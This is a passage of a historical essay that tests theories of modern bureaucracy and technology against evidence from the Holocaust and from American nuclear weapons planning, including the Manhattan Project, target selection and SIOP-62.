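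The engineers of J. A. Topf & Söhne in Erfurt are a better case for Bauman, because more is known about their motives. The firm made brewing equipment and industrial furnaces, with a small department for crematorium ovens. Its engineer Kurt Prüfer designed a triple oven for Auschwitz. While the large crematoria there were still under construction, his senior colleague Fritz Sander proposed a rival design, in which bodies would slide down into the fire and serve as fuel for the next ones. Sander had shown no interest in cremation before, and *Time* attributes his invention to an office feud between the two men. *The Site and Its History*, published by Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne, the memorial museum in the old factory, adds that the firm applied for a patent on Sander's oven with full knowledge of the gassing.

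Money hardly explains this. According to Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne's *Topf & Sons as Partners of the SS*, the SS orders were insignificant for the firm's turnover and brought personal advantages to only a few employees. Hatred does not explain much either, since the Topf brothers kept on a bookkeeper whose father was Jewish. When Soviet officers interrogated Sander in 1946, he told them he had seen it as his duty as a German engineer to put his knowledge at the country's service, as an aircraft designer does in wartime. As a prisoner he had reasons to say this, but it fits what he did and is very close to what Marcuse meant by technological rationality.

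The railway ran the deportations as ordinary business. It charged the SS the third-class fare for each passenger, with half price for groups of at least four hundred, and small children travelled free. In Claude Lanzmann's film *Shoah* (1985), Hilberg goes through a timetable order for trains that reach Treblinka full and leave empty, and points out that nobody had stamped it secret. Lanzmann also filmed Walter Stier, who had scheduled such trains from an office in Cracow. Stier said he had been far too busy at his desk to find out what happened at Treblinka.

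His superiors did know. In July 1942 Albert Ganzenmüller, the state secretary in the transport ministry, informed Himmler's adjutant Karl Wolff that a train carrying 5,000 Jews was now leaving Warsaw for Treblinka every day. Wolff replied that he was delighted. The same trains ran equally well for a man who said he had noticed nothing and for one who was pleased.

### How the victims died

Purpose-built installations account for a little under half of the six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, though most people associate it with gas chambers. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* gives the current figures. About 2.7 million Jews died at the five killing centres, including those who died at Auschwitz by means other than gassing. The Germans and their helpers shot about 2 million, in more than 1,500 places. Another 800,000 to 1,000,000 died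 in ghettos and camps from hunger, disease and ill-treatment, and at least 250,000 died in other violence.

Shooting needed much less equipment. At Babi Yar outside Kiev, German police and SS men shot 33,771 Jews in two days in September 1941, by their own count. In Lithuania, SS Colonel Karl Jäger reported 137,346 victims by 1 December 1941 and listed them by date and town. Jäger's list shows that shooting was also organised, with targets and bookkeeping. But the killers used rifles, lorries and local volunteers, and they murdered most of Lithuania's Jews before the first killing centre opened.

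The strongest evidence for industrial killing comes from Operation Reinhard, the murder of the Jews of occupied Poland, mostly at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. The mathematical biologist Lewi Stone calculated the number of deaths in each month from tables of deportation trains compiled by the Israeli historian Yitzhak Arad. Stone (2019), in *Quantifying the Holocaust*, put the toll at more than 1.47 million in about 100 days from late July 1942, which is roughly 14,700 a day and about a quarter of all Holocaust victims. In The Conversation, Stone explained that the figure includes people shot outside the camps. The surge followed an order from Hitler to speed up the killing, and it ended because hardly any Jews were left in the area.

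The number is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported Stone's count for the three months as 1.32 million, 292,000 of them shot. BuzzFeed News' *The Nazis Killed 25% Of The Holocaust's Victims In Just Three Months* quotes the historian Christian Gerlach, who thought Stone's estimate too high. Gerlach thought that Arad's data relied too heavily on survivors' testimony, and he cited an SS telegram, intercepted by the British in 1943, as implying about the same number of deaths, 1.32 million, for the whole operation, which lasted much longer than three months. Some of the disagreement may come from what each man counted, because the telegram listed arrivals at camps and left out people shot in their home towns. Subtracting the 292,000 people shot from the 1.32 million in Stone's count leaves about a million killed in the gas chambers in three months, which is compatible with the telegram's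 total.

Even the lower figure is appalling, and the SS reached it with primitive equipment. The Wire describes the gas as fumes from tank engines. The first gas chamber at Belzec was a wooden hut with sand packed between its double walls. Each of the three camps had about twenty or thirty German staff and a hundred or so guards, mostly former Soviet prisoners. None had crematoria like the ones Topf built, so the SS buried the bodies and later burned them on grates made of railway track. Bauman's claim that the killers used weapons that "only the most advanced science could supply" is wrong for the deadliest phase of the Holocaust.

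The gas vans were not much better. August Becker, an SS chemist, inspected them in the occupied Soviet Union in the spring of 1942. In a letter to Rauff that became evidence at the main Nuremberg trial, he complained that the newer model skidded and could not be used after half an hour of rain (transcript on the French history site PHDN, 1945). He added that drivers pressed the accelerator to the floor to finish sooner, so people suffocated instead of falling asleep as planned (Becker, 1942).

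To assess the capacity claim, we should ask which parts of rational organisation the killers needed. They certainly needed railways in Poland. Repairs to the line near Sobibor nearly halted large transports there from the end of July until October 1942. At Treblinka the first commandant accepted more trains than his staff could handle, bodies piled up, and the SS had to stop transports for about a week. Planning mattered even more in western Europe, where the victims lived far from any killing site. Eichmann's *Letter on the Beginning of Deportations from Western Europe* (1942) announced that daily trains would deport 40,000 Jews from France, 40,000 from the Netherlands and 10,000 from Belgium. By the end of that year the Germans had deported about 42,000 from France, 39,000 from the Netherlands and 17,000 from Belgium.

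In a later chapter, Bauman borrowed a calculation from the psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver to show what an organised state adds to mass killing. The rioters of November 1938 killed about a hundred Jews in Germany, and at a hundred a day it would take more than 160 years to kill six million. The comparison is unfair, because nobody had told those rioters to kill every Jew they could find. At Iași in Romania in 1941, soldiers, police and civilians killed at least 13,000 Jews within about a week.

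The deaths of Soviet prisoners of war count against the view that killing at such speed required factories. Gerlach pointed out that nearly 2 million of them died in German hands in four months of 1941 and 1942, or over 16,000 a day. That is at least as fast as Stone's peak rate, and the army did it largely by keeping men behind barbed wire in winter without enough food. A modern army had captured them, so organisation was still involved. The history supports the capacity claim for a state that controls its territory and can register, move and confine people. It gives little support to the idea that advanced technology made killing on this scale possible.

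### Killing at close range

Shooting about 2 million Jews took a great many men. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) studies one unit, Reserve Police Battalion 101. It had nearly 500 men from the Hamburg area, most of them middle-aged, working-class and too old for the army. On 13 July 1942 they reached the Polish village of Józefów with orders to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was in tears. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward.

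The others walked into the woods with their victims, one policeman to each, made them lie down and shot them in the neck. They killed about 1,500 people that day. Browning estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of those assigned to the firing squads dropped out, at the start or after a few shots, and no one was seriously punished for it. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 more on trains to Treblinka. There was no machine or desk between these men and the people they shot. Browning explained their behaviour mainly by conformity and deference to authority, arguing that most of the men found it harder to leave the killing to their comrades than to take part.

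The battalion's later history allows a rough comparison within one group of men. The shooting at Józefów had upset many of them badly, so their superiors gave most of the later shooting to auxiliaries and used the battalion to clear ghettos. In August it helped to load about 5,000 Jews at Parczew onto trains for Treblinka. More people died as a result than at Józefów, yet the men remembered little of it when prosecutors questioned them twenty years later. This is evidence for the detachment claim. By the autumn, though, the policemen were hunting down Jews hidden in the forests and shooting them in small groups, and officers usually had enough volunteers. Distance had made killing easier while the men were still squeamish, but after some practice they could kill without it.

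Daniel Goldhagen used the same interrogations in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and thought Browning had missed the obvious motive. He argued that German culture had long contained an "eliminationist antisemitism", a belief that Jews were a deadly enemy who had to be removed one way or another. On his account, the policemen killed because they thought it was right. He pointed to conduct that obedience does not explain. Men tormented victims they were about to shoot and posed for photographs, and one captain brought his pregnant wife to a ghetto clearance. In the last weeks of the war, guards on a march from the Helmbrechts camp kept killing Jewish women after Himmler had ordered them to stop.

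The public bought Goldhagen's book in huge numbers, but most specialists attacked it. Ruth Bettina Birn, who knew the interrogation records from her work on Canadian war-crimes cases, accused him of choosing the passages that suited him. Browning pointed out that the battalion included fourteen men from Luxembourg, who had grown up outside the supposed German culture that Goldhagen blamed, and that the testimony contained no sign that they had behaved differently. Germans also murdered disabled Germans and starved Soviet prisoners, so they could evidently kill people without believing in a Jewish conspiracy. Before 1933, antisemitic violence had been much worse in Russia than in Germany.

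These are strong objections to Goldhagen's account of German history, but he had a fair point about the evidence. Under German law, killing from "base motives" such as racial hatred counts as murder, which carries a heavier penalty than other killing. A policeman under interrogation therefore had a strong reason not to mention hatred and to talk about his comrades instead. Browning knew this and tried to allow for it, but the interrogations probably still make the men look less antisemitic than they were.

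### Managers who believed in it

A defender of Bauman can say that he was mainly concerned with offices and that gunmen were never his best example. Bauman wrote that the SS leaders counted "on discipline, not ideological dedication". He thought the Section of Administration and Economy was in charge of the destruction, and he took its name as a fairly honest description of its work. He had misunderstood its job, which was to run the concentration camps, including Auschwitz. A different SS office organised deportations, and a separate staff in Lublin ran Operation Reinhard.

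Michael Thad Allen later studied this department in *The Business of Genocide* (2002) and found that its middle managers had convictions of their own and were not neutral technicians. Many believed in racial supremacy, German settlement of the East and modern management, and saw no conflict between these beliefs. Hans Kammler, who headed its construction office and was ultimately responsible for the crematoria at Auschwitz, had a doctorate in engineering and had joined the party before Hitler took power. Allen thought Kammler's engineers worked well together because they agreed on their goals. SS offices that lacked such agreement, or basic competence, did badly. For example, the SS used prisoners to build an enormous brickworks near Sachsenhausen, then found that the manufacturing process did not suit the local clay.

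Michael Wildt's study of the Reich Security Main Office, which sent out the shooting squads, reached a similar conclusion. Most of the office's leaders were university-educated and had been radical nationalists since their student days, and many moved back and forth between desks in Berlin and killing units in the East. Bauman quotes one of them, Otto Ohlendorf, telling his judges at Nuremberg that as a soldier he had surrendered his conscience to a great machine in which he was only a cog. But Ohlendorf had joined the Nazi party in 1925, aged eighteen, and he was on trial for his life when he said this.

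Bauman was right that the SS disliked uncontrolled violence. In 1943 an SS court sentenced an officer named Max Täubner to ten years for massacring Jews on his own initiative, letting his men become savage and taking photographs. But the judges expressly declined to punish him for the killings themselves, because they believed the Jews had to be exterminated.

Jeffrey Herf, an American historian, had described the outlook behind this in *Reactionary Modernism* (1984). He showed that the writer Ernst Jünger, the economist Werner Sombart and a number of engineers loved technology while rejecting liberalism and the Enlightenment. Earlier historians had often assumed that right-wing Germans hated machines and longed for the village. The men Herf studied treated machines as expressions of German will and soul, and blamed whatever they disliked about industry on Jews and finance. Goebbels spoke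 of a "steely romanticism". Herf argued explicitly against Horkheimer and Adorno that Germany had suffered from too little Enlightenment, because it had adopted modern engineering without the liberal politics that accompanied it elsewhere.

This fits the evidence about Kammler and Ohlendorf much better than the idea of reason without ends does, and it is close to the view Marcuse had reached by 1942. It does less to explain Sander, who seems to have wanted a better oven than Prüfer's.

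The history therefore supports only a modest version of the detachment claim. Offices and long chains of tasks drew in thousands of people, such as railway clerks and furnace engineers, who would probably never have volunteered to shoot anyone, and their work made the killing larger and faster. But the men who planned it mostly knew what they were doing and wanted to do it, and men who could see their victims' faces killed hundreds of thousands of people. Gas did not always keep the killers at a distance either. According to the translation in *Report on Jews in the Ukraine* (1942), Becker complained that several units made their own men unload the bodies from the vans.

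### Labour and trains

Bauman also claimed that the Holocaust at no point came "in conflict with the principles of rationality". Many Germans in charge of war production thought it did. In December 1941 Peter-Heinz Seraphim, an economist with the armaments inspectorate in Ukraine, asked who was supposed to produce anything there if the Germans shot the Jews and let the prisoners of war die. Seraphim had made his career with an antisemitic treatise on the Jews. That same month, the ministry for the occupied East told its officials in the Baltic that economic considerations should play no part in settling the Jewish question.

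The army tried again in September 1942, at the height of Operation Reinhard. General Curt von Gienanth, the military commander in occupied Poland, reported that 300,000 of the about one million industrial workers there were Jews, including 100,000 skilled men, and asked to keep the Jewish workers until Poles could replace them. He soon lost his command. Himmler agreed to hold some of the workers in camps for a time, but wrote that they too must disappear one day, as the Führer wished.

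On the whole, the deportations did not deprive the army of trains, though historians used to say they did. Alfred Mierzejewski, a historian of the German railway, estimated that it carried about three million Jews to their deaths in some 2,000 trains, at a time when it ran over 20,000 trains a day. When rail capacity was short, as before the summer offensive of 1942, the army had the deportations suspended until its own traffic had gone through. The waste of labour is therefore a much better example of irrationality than the use of trains.

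Bauman could answer that all this was rational given the goal. If a government wants to be rid of every Jew, killing the skilled workers among them is an efficient step towards that. In Weber's terms, the procedure was formally rational. But on that definition any goal pursued with some competence is rational, including a vendetta, so the claim no longer identifies anything particular to modern society. It also leaves the goal unexplained. Bauman tries to explain it with the idea of the gardening state, which does account for the thoroughness of the killing. But it doesn't explain why German planners wanted to eliminate Jews when Swedish planners, who had plenty of social engineering and a programme of forced sterilisation, did not.

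### What one case can settle

A single well-documented case can refute a general claim. The shootings at Józefów show that people do not need distance to kill, and Sander's patent application shows that an engineer can contribute to mass murder without any visible hatred. The files can also show who knew what and the order in which things happened.

The historical evidence is much less help in showing that genocide requires modern bureaucracy. Testing that claim means looking for genocides without such bureaucracy, and Bauman admitted that there had been massacres "not far removed from genocide" that used no modern administration. He could still call bureaucracy necessary for the Holocaust because he included bureaucratic thoroughness in what he meant by "the Holocaust", which makes the claim true by definition. The claim that bureaucratic culture makes genocide more probable has even weaker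 support, since nobody can estimate a probability from one event. An essay in Azure (2010) criticises the case against modernity for emphasising some parts of the modern project and obscuring others. Independent courts and a free press are also modern, and Hitler's government had abolished both before it built any camp for killing Jews.

The history does allow comparison between places within the Holocaust. About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died, and about one quarter of those in France. The capacity claim would predict this difference, because the Dutch had an unusually complete population register and their civil servants kept it up to date for the occupiers. But the SS also dominated the occupation government in the Netherlands, the country had no mountains to hide in, and the French government became less willing to hand over its own citizens when the public objected.

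Romania had a less efficient administration than either, and its soldiers and police killed at least 280,000 Jews, mostly by shooting, forced marches, hunger and disease. In the summer of 1942 its government agreed to let the Germans deport the roughly 300,000 Jews who remained in the rest of the country. German railway officials met in Berlin in September and scheduled the trains to Belzec. That October the dictator Ion Antonescu, who had ordered many of the earlier massacres, changed his mind, and the trains never ran. One reason was that he was beginning to doubt that Germany would win.

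## The evidence from the making and planning of nuclear weapons

The Romanian trains never ran because one man with the power to stop them changed his mind. Nobody with comparable power tried to stop the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, when the German bomb that the Americans had feared turned out not to exist. The project is therefore the usual example of the momentum claim, that technical projects continue after their original purpose has lapsed.

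The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable, because two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Leo Szilard and other physicists who had fled Hitler knew how good their former colleagues were. The US Army took over the American bomb project in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. By the summer of 1944 about 125,000 people were working on it, and by the end of 1945 it had cost nearly two billion dollars. Most of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which produced the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs, accounted for only about four per cent of the cost.

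Groves wanted people to know only what they needed for their own jobs. At Oak Ridge, young women straight out of high school turned knobs on control panels to keep needles in the right place, without being told that they were separating bomb-grade uranium from the ordinary kind. They fit Anders's description of people who do a small job and never see what it is for. But operators who had never heard of the bomb had no moral doubts about it for the organisation to weaken. The detachment claim is about people who know enough to object, and most of those people worked at Los Alamos, where the secrecy between departments was weakest. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, disliked Groves's rules so much that he left after about six weeks. *Minutes of Meetings*, from the Military Policy Committee that supervised Groves, records his resignation. Oppenheimer continued to hold a weekly meeting where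 scientists could discuss the whole bomb, so they knew what they were making.

### Why the work went on

In November 1944 an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Work at Los Alamos went on as fast as before. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once this was clear was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British team.

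In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. In a passage of the same article quoted by Miller (2005), he explains that he had joined the project wanting the bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. He stayed for some months after the dinner because he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut (quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*). He resigned when he learned that they had given up, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

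Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious and wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some were afraid for their careers. But he thought that most scientists had no scruples and were happy to let others decide how to use their work. That attitude is close to what Marcuse called technological rationality, though the evidence for it here is one man's recollection, forty years later, of people who stayed when he left.

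The claim of momentum fits the scientists better than the government, which had new reasons to build the bomb before the old one lapsed. In May 1943 Groves's supervisors were already discussing where to drop the first bomb, and they favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk in the Pacific. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a private note that they might use it against Japan. Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy, which supports Rotblat's memory of the dinner. The government's decision to continue therefore does not count as momentum. Many of the scientists, however, had joined because of Hitler and seem to have looked for another reason only when they needed one.

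The project's cost also mattered. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior adviser, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate the project relentlessly if it produced nothing. Harry Truman learned the details only that April, after Roosevelt's death. Groves later described Truman's decision as essentially one not to interfere with existing plans, which seems about right. But Truman was also at war with Japan, and he would probably have wanted the bomb even if it had cost a tenth as much.

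Some scientists objected to the government's plans for using the bomb. In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the German émigré James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island. Oppenheimer and three other senior physicists replied on 16 June that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They recommended direct military use, though they added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first heard the terms of surrender and refused them. Groves held on to the petition, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. When the laboratory polled 150 scientists that month, only 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was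 militarily most effective. The largest group, 46 per cent, preferred a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, but that phrase could have covered an attack on a city.

### Choosing a city

The Target Committee (1945), a group of officers and scientists, met in Oppenheimer's office on 10 and 11 May. It sought important targets in urban areas more than three miles across that a blast could damage effectively and that the air force was unlikely to have bombed by August. Kyoto came first on its list because it had a million inhabitants and was an intellectual centre, so the committee thought its people would be "more apt to appreciate the significance" of the weapon. Hiroshima came second because it had an army depot, was the right size, and was surrounded by hills that would probably focus the blast. The committee recommended against aiming at a small military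 target by itself, because the bomb might miss and be wasted.

The members also considered sending bombers with incendiaries straight afterwards, since the city's firemen would probably be unable to fight the fires. They thought it better to wait a day, partly to photograph the bomb's damage before the incendiaries added to it. The minutes summarise a paper by Oppenheimer on radiation in two recommendations, both about keeping American aircraft at a safe distance. The committee wanted its new device to work as well as possible, on a city as on any other target, and the minutes show no sign that it hated the Japanese.

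In *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'*, the historian Sean Malloy traces how cities became the target. Malloy writes that officials in Washington at first discussed a military target, and that the assumption that the bomb was for cities apparently arose at Los Alamos in 1943–44, largely from technical worries about delivering the bomb and detonating it. When some high officials later had doubts about killing civilians, these earlier technical decisions and the wish to use the bomb quickly helped to overcome those doubts. This is good evidence for a version of the momentum claim in which a technical choice settles a moral question before anyone has asked it.

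But politicians could still intervene in the choice of targets. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, vetoed Kyoto because it was Japan's most cherished cultural centre, and Nagasaki took its place on the list (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*). His veto changed which city the Americans would bomb but did not reopen the question of whether to bomb cities. On 21 June the committee that advised him recommended a "war plant surrounded by or adjacent to homes" as the target (quoted in Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House*, 1945). By then the Americans had burned most of Tokyo and planned to destroy every other major Japanese city by the new year. The air force had already given up its scruples about killing civilians when it bombed cities with petrol and magnesium, so the atomic bomb can't be what destroyed those scruples.

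The committee also wanted the first use to be spectacular enough for the whole world to understand what the weapon was. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, this was particularly important for showing American power to the Soviet Union. If so, the city's destruction had a diplomatic purpose, which further weakens the idea that the project continued after the reasons for it were gone.

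### "Technically sweet"

Critics of technology often quote Oppenheimer, who told a government board in 1954 that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb.

Oppenheimer was answering a question about the hydrogen bomb at a 1954 hearing to decide whether he was a security risk. One of the charges was that he had obstructed the bomb. In October 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build one, and he had signed a statement that it might become a weapon of genocide. He told the board that the 1949 design was poor, and that he stopped objecting when Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a far better one in 1951. It was in his interest to say this, because it made his opposition look like a technical judgement that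 he had since corrected.

If he meant it, it is a damning admission, since a neater design does not make a weapon of genocide any less genocidal. But it is much weaker evidence of why the United States built the hydrogen bomb. Technical sweetness may have persuaded the physicists, but Truman ordered the work in January 1950, a year before anyone had a workable design, because the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb the previous August.

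### The war plan

The United States had about a thousand nuclear warheads when Dwight Eisenhower became President in 1953 and more than eighteen thousand in 1960. The air force, the navy and the regional commanders each planned their own attacks, and several of them targeted the same places. Eisenhower wanted a single plan to remove this waste. The result was SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, which took effect in April 1961.

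*The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) collects the declassified documents on how the planners worked. They began with a database of some 4,100 possible targets and grouped about 2,600 installations into 1,060 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Then they applied damage criteria, such as a 90 per cent probability of severe damage to Soviet nuclear forces. A bomber or missile had only about a three in four chance of reaching its target, so the planners assigned several weapons to the same point.

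If each weapon has probability *p* of destroying the target, and failures are independent, then *n* weapons will destroy it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To reach a required probability *D*, the planner needs *n* = log(1 − *D*) / log(1 − *p*) weapons. Raising *D* from 90 to 99 per cent doubles the number of weapons, and lowering it to 70 per cent cuts the number roughly in half. Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, gave these ratios to the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, in February 1961. The seemingly technical choice of one percentage could therefore double or halve the whole force.

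For 202 of the aiming points, the planners wanted 97 per cent assurance that at least one weapon would arrive. If each weapon has a three in four chance of arriving, two give about 94 per cent assurance and three give about 98, so a target would be assigned three. There is then about a 42 per cent chance that all three arrive. When McNamara asked how many weapons the planners would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki, the answer was three of 80 kilotons each, with a combined yield about eleven times that of the Nagasaki bomb.

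A full American first strike would deliver 3,240 weapons, and retaliation with only the forces on alert would deliver 1,706. Burr cites estimates found by the journalist Fred Kaplan that the alert force would kill 175 million Russians and Chinese, and the full force 285 million. The title of the National Security Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also lists 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning for the Pentagon, recalled in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the Joint Chiefs of Staff answered a White House question about deaths with a graph that rose from 275 million to 325 million in six months for the Soviet Union and China alone. Including deaths in eastern Europe and in neutral and allied countries downwind, Ellsberg put the total at about 600 million, or a hundred Holocausts. That total is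 hard to check, but his figures for the Soviet Union and China roughly agree with Kaplan's.

Many senior people disliked the plan, including the heads of the army and the navy. Eisenhower said it frightened the devil out of him. At the final briefing David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, asked whether the Americans could leave China out of the attack if it was not in the war. According to Kaplan, who relied on interviews, General Thomas Power of the Strategic Air Command answered that he hoped nobody would think of that, because "it would really screw up the plan". Shoup replied that a plan that killed millions of Chinese when it was not even their war was not a good plan. Burr prints the memorandum in which Shoup repeated the objection. Shoup had less to lose than his colleagues, because the Marines had hardly any part in nuclear war, but his objection was right and anyone in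 the room could have raised it.

Power's reply is a clear example of what Weber called formal rationality. Protecting the plan had become the goal, and sparing tens of millions of Chinese would have disrupted it. George Decker, the army's chief of staff, saw how this had happened and complained that the plan reflected the forces available instead of a precise objective. The planners found targets for the weapons they had, then concluded from those targets that they needed more. The National Security Archive (2018) reports that in later years each Soviet installation that intelligence discovered went on the target list and raised the number of warheads the Pentagon said it required.

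But interests drove the process too. The Strategic Air Command gained money and authority from a long target list. The navy argued for a small force on submarines, which it would operate, and lost. It had also lost an argument about computers, in which the air force claimed that only its own headquarters had machines capable of preparing the plan. The navy then found that those machines did less than 5 per cent of the targeting. Later presidents did get changes, although slowly. The next plan let them withhold some attacks, and by the late 1970s they had limited options. SIOP-62 is also not strictly a case of momentum, because deterring the Soviet Union was still a reasonable purpose in 1961, though the organisation planned far more killing than that purpose required.

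### The fires nobody counted

Fire did much of the damage at Hiroshima. A large nuclear explosion starts fires over a huge area, and these can merge into one and often destroy more than the blast does. Yet the planners of SIOP-62, and their successors for decades, counted only damage from blast, even though the government had plenty of physicists and the ruins of two Japanese cities to study. Lynn Eden, a sociologist at Stanford, tried to explain this omission in *Whole World on Fire* (2004).

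Eden attributed the neglect of fire damage to routine. American airmen before the Second World War had hoped to destroy particular factories with explosives, so their analysts learned to predict how blast damages buildings. After 1945 many of the same people worked out the effects of nuclear weapons by extending these methods, but they had no comparable method for fire. Because they could not predict fire damage, they called it unpredictable and saw little reason to pay for research on it. Scientists produced a usable method in the late 1980s, and the government came close to adopting it but dropped the programme in the early 1990s.

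Ignoring fire made each bomb look weaker and so helped the air force ask for more of them. Eden thought routine explained the omission better than self-interest did, and much of her evidence supports her. But by 1961 the admirals had pointed out the omission in writing, as had George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, so the planners knew from then on what they were leaving out. Routine may explain how the omission began, but the planners' indifference after 1961 was probably easier because counting fire would have meant fewer weapons for them.

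Her finding is awkward for the critics of technology as well as for the planners. Horkheimer and Ellul feared that reason had become too good at choosing means, but the war planners, who calculated to the nearest per cent, overlooked one of the main effects of the weapon they planned to use.

### The people who did the work

Carol Cohn, an American academic, spent a year among specialists in nuclear strategy after attending a summer workshop with them in 1984. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) she described likeable, humorous men who talked about "clean bombs" and "collateral damage" and patted missiles when they toured a submarine base. She learned their language so that they would take her seriously, and found that it was enjoyable to speak and made the subject much less frightening. But once she was fluent, she could no longer say what she had come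 to say. The vocabulary had many words for what happens to weapons but very few for what happens to people, and its nearest equivalent to "peace" was "strategic stability".

Marcuse had collected phrases like these from newspapers. Cohn's account is better evidence for the detachment claim, because she had opposed nuclear weapons and observed the change in herself. But she was one observer at one centre, and she did not show that the language changed anyone's decisions. Surgeons also use unemotional language, which probably helps them to operate. Kistiakowsky had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and spoke the planners' language perfectly, but he was still appalled.

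The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear campaigner, lived near the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California in the late 1980s. He expected to find people who avoided thinking about what they did. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he reports that the weapons scientists included liberals and churchgoers and had moral reasons for their work. Nearly all believed that they designed nuclear weapons so that nobody would use them. Some thought this work more ethical than designing conventional weapons, which armies use all the time.

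This counts against any simple claim that the weapons scientists were detached, since they gave reasons for their work. But Gusterson thought the laboratory helped form their convictions. New scientists learned to trust deterrence as they learned the work, and a successful nuclear test gave a designer both status and the feeling that human beings had the weapon under control. A defender of Marcuse could say that people who get their ethics from their employer have adjusted to it very thoroughly. But anti-nuclear campaigners also got many of their convictions from one another, which doesn't show that they were wrong. Knowing where the scientists' convictions came from likewise doesn't settle whether deterrence was a good reason for their work.

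### Was it prudent?

The economist Thomas Schelling developed much of the theory of deterrence. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so for fear that the other is about to. Nuclear powers are in the same position if whoever strikes first can disarm the other. Schelling concluded that each side is safer if both have weapons that would survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, because then neither gains by striking first. On this view, a weapon that can destroy the enemy's missiles is more dangerous than one that can't, even if the second would kill more people.

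The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that more countries with nuclear weapons might be better. A leader who starts an ordinary war can hope to win it with few losses, but one who attacks a nuclear power may lose his capital city within the hour. Waltz thought that even foolish leaders would understand this.

These arguments are a serious answer to Anders, who treated such calculations as a symptom of blindness, but they don't defend SIOP-62. Waltz held that a small force is enough to deter if it can survive an attack, and that more weapons add nothing. American officials who proposed a similar policy, called "finite deterrence", in 1960 and 1961 ran into what the National Security Archive calls more powerful interests and conflicting policy imperatives. Prudence can explain a US arsenal of a few hundred warheads, and perhaps rather more to be safe, but not one of eighteen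 thousand.

The political scientist Scott Sagan objected that Waltz had written about states, although organisations control the weapons. In October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the US air force launched a long-range missile from Vandenberg, its base in California. The launch was a test scheduled before the crisis, and nobody had cancelled it, even though crews at the same base had since fitted nuclear warheads to other missiles. The Soviets either did not notice the launch or did not mistake it for an attack. The test was the kind of routine Eden described, and it could have led to a great many deaths.

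The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence for deterrence than it sounds. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been about 46 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would have been about 10 per cent. The record therefore makes a very high annual risk unlikely, but it is compatible with a risk that no sensible person would accept.

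### Giving bombs up

South Africa is the clearest counterexample to the momentum claim. It built six atomic bombs in secret and was working on a seventh. By 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was fading, so the government no longer faced an enemy that justified the bombs. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Critics suspect that he also wanted to keep the bombs from a future black government. Either way, the government decided that it did not want the weapons and got rid of them within about two years. The programme was small, however, and no other country that built its own bombs has given them up.

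The larger arsenals shrank too. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running estimate, puts the world total at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, a fall of 83 per cent. Most of the fall came in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended. Moscow and Washington scrapped most of their tens of thousands of warheads rather than finding new reasons to keep them, which counts against the view that nuclear arsenals simply sustain themselves.

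The American weapons laboratories are better evidence of momentum. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and for years designed no new warheads. The laboratories lost staff at first, but they soon had large budgets again, for lasers and supercomputers to help maintain the old warheads without testing them. The warheads did need maintenance, and Russia still had thousands of its own, but it is hard to believe that a government starting from nothing would have decided it needed two complete laboratories for designing nuclear weapons.

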